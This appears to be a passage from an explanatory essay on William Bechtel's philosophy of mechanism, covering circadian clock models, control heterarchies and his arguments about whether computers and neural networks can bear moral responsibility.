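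The second term is the rate at which an enzyme destroys the RNA. The enzyme's maximum rate is v_m, and K_m is the amount of RNA at which it works at half that rate. When there is a lot of RNA, the enzyme is already working near its maximum rate, so adding more RNA hardly speeds it up. Goodwin had assumed that the rate of destruction is proportional to the amount of RNA. Changes like this one make oscillations possible with a realistic n.

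Four more equations describe how the cell makes PER, adds phosphate groups to it in two steps, and then either destroys it or moves it into the nucleus. These steps add delay. Goldbeter solved the equations numerically and found that, for some parameter values, the amounts of RNA and protein cycle about every 24 hours and return to the same cycle after a disturbance.

This shows that such a loop can keep time, but not that flies keep time this way. Goldbeter had to choose many of his values without measurements. PER also lacks the region it would need to bind to DNA, so it must act on its gene through other molecules, which the model leaves out.

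In *On the Incompatibility of Dynamical Biological Mechanisms and Causal Graph Theory* (2014), the philosopher Marcel Weber uses Goldbeter's model to argue against a popular account of causes. That account represents causes as a graph of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that changing A alone would change B. Weber argues that the rate at which the RNA changes affects what the clock does, but that nobody can alter the amount of RNA while leaving its rate of change alone, so the graph has to omit a cause. One could reply that the rate is a consequence of the current amounts, which the graph does include. Even so, we could not tell from the arrows alone whether the loop cycles or settles down, which is what Bechtel and Abrahamsen wanted the equations to show.

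### Can a model explain without a mechanism?

David Kaplan and Bechtel (2011) argued that equations for how behaviour changes over time explain only when they describe the operations of a mechanism, as Goldbeter's do. They were replying to some researchers who had argued that such equations are an alternative to mechanistic explanation.

Daniel Weiskopf, a former student of Bechtel's who had written with him about Fodor's theory of concepts, raised a more difficult objection the same year. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, Weiskopf argues that good models of the mind can explain what people do even if the models' components match no identifiable parts of the brain. One of his examples is a network by John Hummel and Irving Biederman that recognizes objects from simple shapes such as cylinders and bricks. The network keeps track of which features belong to the same shape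 by making the units for those features fire in step, using special links that carry signals instantly. No connection in a brain can do that, as Hummel and Biederman knew. Yet their model accounts for which views of an object people find easy to recognize, and it predicts what would happen if the picture were changed.

Part of Bechtel's answer is that a mechanistic explanation can leave out a great deal of detail. Arnon Levy and Bechtel (2013) argue that the pattern of connections between parts is sometimes enough to explain what a system does, and that researchers are then right to ignore what the parts are made of. For example, delayed negative feedback can produce oscillations in both a heating system and a fly. Bechtel and Oron Shagrir (2015) defend the neuroscientist David Marr's view that we need three accounts of any information-processing system: what it computes and why, which representations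 and steps it uses, and how its physical parts carry them out. On this view, a psychologist's model belongs to the second account and describes a mechanism without giving its anatomy.

This deals with models that are merely abstract, but not with instant links, which are false. Weiskopf is right that the model explains something as it stands, since it shows why some views are harder to recognize than others. But whether people recognize objects this way depends on whether something in the brain does the job of those links, and only brain research can settle that. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, finds it a little strange that the dispute continues, since philosophers roughly agree that a mechanistic explanation gives information about a mechanism. Much of the disagreement is over how much information is enough.

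### Shared parts and many controllers

Bechtel himself had doubts about his account. In a talk abstract published by the University of Cincinnati, he writes that he and Richardson had been guided by the cases they happened to investigate, and that later research in biology had made him revise their account.

Mechanisms turned out to be less separate than Bechtel had thought. In the 1990s circadian researchers mostly studied the clock in isolation, but they later found that it affects metabolism, the immune system and mood, and that these also affect the clock. Bechtel now holds that mechanisms often share parts, so that activity in one alters another. As with fermentation, the assumption that mechanisms are independent had been only a first guess. The 2005 definition of a mechanism still holds, because it already made the choice of parts depend on what we want to explain. But this means there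 may be no single correct list of the mechanisms in a cell.

The account also did not cover what makes a mechanism act when it should. Bechtel worked on this problem mainly with the philosopher Leonardo Bich. Bechtel and Bich (2021) distinguish production mechanisms, which obtain food, build and repair the body or move it, from control mechanisms, which regulate them. A control mechanism measures something and uses the measurement to change how another mechanism operates.

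The bacterium *E. coli* is a simple example, in which receptors and a small protein control the motors that move the cell. It swims forward when the motors turn its flagella one way, and tumbles to a new direction when they turn them the other way. When the receptors on its surface detect less food, an enzyme attached to them adds phosphate to the protein, which drifts to the motors and makes a tumble more likely. When the receptors detect more food, tumbles become rarer and the bacterium keeps swimming forward.

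Bechtel argues that controllers usually form a heterarchy, in which many controllers act on the same mechanism and none has overall control. The mechanism itself combines their signals. He reserves the idea of a hierarchy for the way parts make up larger wholes.

His main example is the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small brain region above where the optic nerves cross. Biologists often call it the master clock, with good reason. Rats lose their daily rhythm of activity when surgeons destroy the nucleus. In 1990 Martin Ralph and colleagues transplanted it between hamsters whose natural daily cycles differed in length, and the recipients took on the donor's cycle length.

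Yet cells in the liver, lungs and other organs also have clocks, which keep running for days in a dish. If mice can eat only during the day, when they normally sleep, their liver clocks shift to match the meals while the suprachiasmatic nucleus continues to follow the light. In *Hierarchy or Heterarchy of Mammalian Circadian Timekeepers?* (2024), Bechtel opposes the hierarchical picture and regards the suprachiasmatic nucleus as one specialized clock among many.

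The feeding experiments support him, since a liver controlled only by the brain's clock would not shift its rhythm to match mealtimes. But the transplants show that the controllers are far from equal. A heterarchy can have one very powerful member, and a biologist who uses "master clock" to mean only the clock that normally synchronizes the others has little to retract.

Bechtel makes a similar case about the brain as a whole. He thinks cognitive neuroscientists concentrate too much on the neocortex, especially its front part, and neglect older regions such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem. With Linus Huang, he wrote *Philosophy of Neuroscience* (2022), a short introduction that discusses the nervous system as a set of control mechanisms and considers whether they form a hierarchy or a heterarchy. He and Bich have also written about how sponges and *Trichoplax*, a tiny flat sea animal,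 eat without neurons. These animals show that an organism can control its behaviour without a brain, but they don't show how much control the cortex has in animals with brains. To find that out, researchers would need something like the feeding experiments, in which two controllers conflict and the animal's behaviour shows which one prevails.

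## Can a computer be responsible? The 1985 paper and what followed

Bechtel published *Attributing Responsibility to Computer Systems* in the journal *Metaphilosophy* in 1985. The paper is about moral responsibility, which makes someone a proper object of praise or blame and requires more than causing something. For example, it makes no sense to blame a loose roof tile for an injury it causes.

His argument, as an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises it, goes like this:

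1. Only something with intentionality, whose states are about something, can be responsible for a decision.
2. A computer could have intentionality, on a modified version of Daniel Dennett's account of "intentional systems".
3. So a computer could be responsible for its decisions.
4. In that case people may not be responsible for the decisions themselves, but they still "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take responsibility".

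The need for intentionality is the easiest part to accept. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, we blame her because she chose it based on her beliefs about the patient and the drug. Without states like these, there would be no decision to blame her for.

Dennett introduced the term "intentional system" in 1971 for anything whose behaviour we can predict by crediting it with beliefs, desires and rationality. His example was a chess-playing computer. Predicting its next move from the physics of its circuits would be hopeless, and predicting it from the program would still be slow. An opponent instead works out the computer's best move and expects it to play that, on the assumption that it knows the position and wants to win.

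On Dennett's definition, however, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's way of predicting it. A chess computer's opponent needs to attribute beliefs to it to predict its moves, but a programmer who works through the code doesn't. That is fine for chess, but whether a machine deserves blame shouldn't depend on who is watching it. Bechtel's later work suggests he thought intentionality needed a firmer basis. In a note to *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks* (1996), he says he has argued for putting neural networks into robots as a way to give them genuine intentionality. Presumably a robot's internal state can then be about a wall because the robot uses it to avoid the wall, whether or not anyone is predicting the robot.

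The move from intentionality to responsibility is too quick as it stands. A dog has beliefs about your dinner, but few people think it is guilty of theft if it eats the food. Dennett himself asked for more than intentionality. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* he calls Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, an intentional system, but says its simple beliefs and desires are "not quite" enough for the guilty mind that criminal law requires. He thought a responsible machine would also need knowledge of the world, something like perception, and beliefs about its own beliefs. HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001*, has all of these. Dennett also noticed that we can seriously ask whether HAL was insane or acting under duress, which would make no sense to ask about a roof tile.

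Bechtel's last claim, that people remain responsible for preparing the machine, matters most in practice. Over two years in the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses that contributed to three deaths. The encyclopedia's newer entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), lists software errors, inadequate testing and a bad interface among the causes. The machine had no beliefs about its patients, and blaming it would only have excused the people responsible. James Moor, John Ladd and several other writers disagreed about much else but agreed with Bechtel that people can't hand all responsibility to computers. Moor wanted to decide case by case which decisions computers should make, except that they should never choose our basic goals and values.

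### Searle's room, regret and intentions

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued in 1992 that computers can't be moral agents because they lack intentionality. They relied on John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer also just manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In his view, our thoughts have intrinsic intentionality, while a computer's symbols have only the meaning we give them, like the words in a book.

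Bechtel answers in another note to the 1996 paper, drawing on work with Abrahamsen. Part of Searle's case is that we know directly what our own thoughts are about. Bechtel thinks this is an illusion that comes from having language. We have more than one system of representation and can use one to describe what is in another. Someone who sees a dog can also tell herself that she is seeing a dog, and this makes it seem as if she knows directly what her visual state is about.

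If he is right, Searle loses one reason for thinking that we have something computers lack. But the man in the room still wouldn't understand Chinese if the room were put inside a robot. As Searle pointed out in 1980, the man could handle signals from the robot's camera without knowing what they were. Bechtel could reply by drawing on his view that beliefs belong to whole persons and not to parts of their brains. No single part of a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either, so the man's ignorance doesn't settle what the whole robot understands, though this reply doesn't show that the robot understands anything.

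John Snapper's objection appeared immediately before Bechtel's article in the same volume of *Metaphilosophy*. Snapper accepted that computers can make deliberate choices, but denied that they can have the right attitude towards those choices, such as regret. Drawing on Aristotle, he concluded that their decisions aren't voluntary and that computers therefore can't be morally responsible. He still wanted victims of computer errors to get compensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he proposed a scheme like malpractice insurance, under which a computer could be liable in civil but not criminal law. Rising premiums would give people a reason to improve the system.

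Intentionality alone doesn't answer this objection, because a state can be about a mistake without involving any regret. But Snapper's condition may be too strict, since a con man who never regrets anything is still to blame for his frauds. Snapper could reply that the con man is at least capable of regret. Some psychopaths may not be, though, and many people would blame them too.

Deborah Johnson's 2006 objection depends on a distinction between two meanings of "intentional". The newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that she accepts that computers have intentionality of a sort, since a program reflects what its designers and users want it to do. But she denies that computers intend anything, because they have no mental states and no purposes that come from freedom to act. She also worries that calling them moral agents draws attention away from the people who make and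 use them.

Bechtel's insistence on the duty to prepare these systems partly answers that worry, but it doesn't show that a computer can intend. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, agrees with Bechtel that the central issue is whether computers can have the right kind of intentional states, not how many human jobs they can do.

### Machines that learn

In 1985 the obvious example of a computer that made expert decisions was a system like MYCIN, which recommended treatments for infections. Its programmers had written rules they got from specialists. If it gave bad advice, someone could find the rule that caused it and ask who had put it there. A neural network has no such written rules, because training sets the strengths of its connections. Bechtel had to test even his own small logic network to find out which lines of a proof it got wrong.

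This is the background to the 1996 paper. Bechtel mentions statistical methods for working out how a trained network behaves, but understanding a mistake afterwards doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen it. He also cites Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's well-known paper on how badly people report their own mental processes. If we often can't explain our own decisions accurately, the fact that a network can't explain its decisions doesn't by itself rule out responsibility.

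Larry May, a philosopher at Washington University, suggested to Bechtel that designers of such systems are like people who get drunk. A drunk man may not be able to foresee or control what he does, but we hold him responsible for getting drunk. Perhaps we should treat designers the same way if they knowingly build something whose behaviour they can't foresee.

Bechtel replied that people build AI systems because they expect them to do a lot of good, for example by solving problems better than we can. He preferred to compare designers with parents. Parents hope their children will do good, but some children will do great harm that nobody could have predicted. We don't blame parents who did their best to raise their children well for what those children do as adults. Bechtel thought we should likewise not hold designers who took due precautions responsible for their artificial agents.

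Bechtel is right that the benefits matter. Getting drunk makes almost everyone's judgement worse, and people lose little by staying sober, whereas patients could die if we gave up a system that finds tumours doctors miss. But benefits only justify taking a risk, and don't settle who should answer for the harm. A drug company also expects its products to do good and can't foresee every side effect, yet we still expect it to run trials, monitor for harm and compensate the people it injures.

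A bigger problem with the comparison to parents is that it excuses designers only if the system is already a responsible agent, which is what Bechtel had set out to show was possible in 1985. We stop blaming parents for a grown child's crimes largely because we can blame the child, but when a two-year-old bites someone, we turn to the parents. If the system isn't a responsible agent, the comparison leaves the victim with nobody to hold responsible. Unlike parents, designers can also choose everything the system learns from, test it thousands of times before anyone relies on it, and withdraw it if it goes wrong. "Due precautions" should therefore require much more of them than of parents.

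Edmund Ronald and Moshe Sipper used the same comparison in 2001, when they predicted that holding manufacturers responsible would eventually stop working for machines that could pass as human in conversation. In 2004 Andreas Matthias gave the general problem its usual name, the "responsibility gap": the less people can control a machine, the less we can reasonably blame them for what it does.

It is also unclear what holding a machine responsible would involve, since switching it off is a punishment only if it has interests. Bechtel acknowledged this problem in 1996 but set it aside, and assumed that researchers would succeed in building agents with motives like ours.

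### Causes, values and emotions

By 2003 he had doubts about how much today's machines could care about anything. That spring he gave the Cardinal Mercier Lectures at the Catholic University of Louvain, which he later revised into *Mental Mechanisms*. In the last lecture, *Mechanism's Bugaboos*, he asked about people instead of computers: if people are mechanisms, how can they be responsible for anything?

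Bechtel rejects the idea that free actions have no cause. If a lectern fell over without any cause, we wouldn't credit it with a decision. If we thought it had fallen in protest at the lecture, we would be giving it a reason, and on many accounts reasons are causes.

For Bechtel, responsibility depends on what kind of cause an action has. Someone who gives to charity under threat deserves no credit. His model of responsible agency is a woman who gives because of her deepest values, can defend them in detail, and couldn't do otherwise without becoming a different person. He suggests that the relevant test is whether she would have acted differently if, after deliberating, she had chosen to.

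Bechtel also tries to calm the fear that if we are mechanisms, others could predict everything we do. He estimates that the brain has about 10^12 neurons with 10^3 connections each, or 10^15 connections in all, many of them in loops and all of them changing with use. The easiest way to find out what such a system will do may be to let it act. This is probably true, but it does little to establish responsibility, since we don't hold the weather responsible even though we can't predict it far ahead. The charitable woman is very easy to predict, and Bechtel is right to give her credit anyway.

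Responsibility is harder to judge when somebody else instilled the values. Bechtel says that a person under mind control isn't responsible. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that programming undermines a robot's autonomy for a similar reason. But the charitable woman didn't choose her upbringing either. If she is responsible and the victim of mind control isn't, it is probably because she can examine what her parents taught her and give it up. A machine that could do the same with its training would also meet that condition.

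Bechtel then returns to computers to consider whether they can have values. A chess program has to represent the goal of checkmate, so one might say that it values winning. But a person might lose on purpose to keep a friend, or fail to do what she thinks best and feel bad about it. Bechtel says that even a machine built to behave this way would not seem to care.

He connects caring with emotion through the case of EVR, a patient of Antonio and Hanna Damasio. After surgeons removed a tumour from the lower middle part of his frontal lobes, EVR's IQ stayed at about 140, but he began turning up late for work and leaving tasks unfinished. Antoine Bechara, working with the Damasios, tested him with four decks of cards. Two decks paid well but lost money overall (ten cards might win $1,000 and lose $1,250), while the other two paid less but made money (ten cards might win $500 and lose $250).

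Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks after 15 to 20 cards, but couldn't explain why until about the fiftieth card. Even before they changed their choices, their skin showed signs of stress when they reached for a bad deck. EVR never had this reaction. He worked out which decks were better and went on choosing the others. The Damasios thought he couldn't act on what he knew because his reasoning had lost its connection with his emotions.

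This is good evidence that emotion matters to human decisions, but weaker evidence that anything with values must have emotions. EVR's brain had evolved to use feelings in making choices and had then lost some of them. A chess program has never had feelings, yet it reliably plays the move it rates highest. It has the link between judgement and action that EVR lacked, but it shows no sign that the result matters to it.

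Bechtel thought a responsible mechanism would need a very special kind of complexity that nobody could yet describe. Human beings were the only clear example of such a mechanism, and people had not yet built an artefact that they held responsible.

Bechtel identifies the agent with the whole person, including the parts she isn't aware of. Some experiments seem to show that the brain starts preparing an action before the person consciously decides on it, which can make it look as if "we" don't decide at all. Bechtel replies that this confuses the self with our picture of ourselves. Conscious deliberation may come too late to start a particular movement but still shape the habits and emotions that lead to later ones.

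In 2007 Bechtel and Abrahamsen published two papers that connected this with biology, *Explaining Human Freedom and Dignity Mechanistically* and *Mental Mechanisms, Autonomous Systems, and Moral Agency*. They argued that we can see how mechanisms give rise to self-direction if we think of them as active, not just reactive. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature and stays there. An organism would die in a similar state, so it has to keep taking in energy and rebuilding itself.

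They drew on the chemoton, Tibor Gánti's model of a minimal living thing, in which one chemical system makes materials, another copies a template and a third builds a membrane around them all. They then turned to agents that change how they interact with their surroundings to keep themselves going. On this account, a mind is a set of controls in something that was already active. Bechtel used the same idea in the last chapter of *Mental Mechanisms* (2008), where a section on these agents comes between his discussions of values and the self.

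Self-maintenance helps explain what the chess program lacks. An organism that fails to find food will die, whereas a program that loses a game is no worse off. But bacteria also keep themselves alive, and nobody holds them responsible. So self-maintenance may explain why things matter to an agent, but not why we can blame it. It also doesn't exclude machines for good. Bechtel writes on his website that living systems, unlike those that humans engineer, are inherently active. This fairly describes existing machines, but it doesn't show that engineers couldn't build one that had to maintain itself.

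### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Most philosophers still deny that current computers are morally responsible, though for different reasons. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that AI systems lack genuine agency partly because they work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". This fits MYCIN better than a language model, which learned most of what it does from training and will take on whatever task a user gives it. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, start from organisms, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen did, and treat their ability to generate action as a major distinction. Semler (2025) lists Friedman and Kahn among the sceptics who think moral agency requires consciousness. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on language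 models, uses Searle's definition of intentionality and holds that a responsible agent must have reasons and commitments and be able to recognise its actions as its own. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap and argues that there is an abundance of responsibility for the harm AI causes, which is closer to May's view of designers than to Bechtel's. Bechtel's list of publications has no title about language models or the responsibility of current AI systems.
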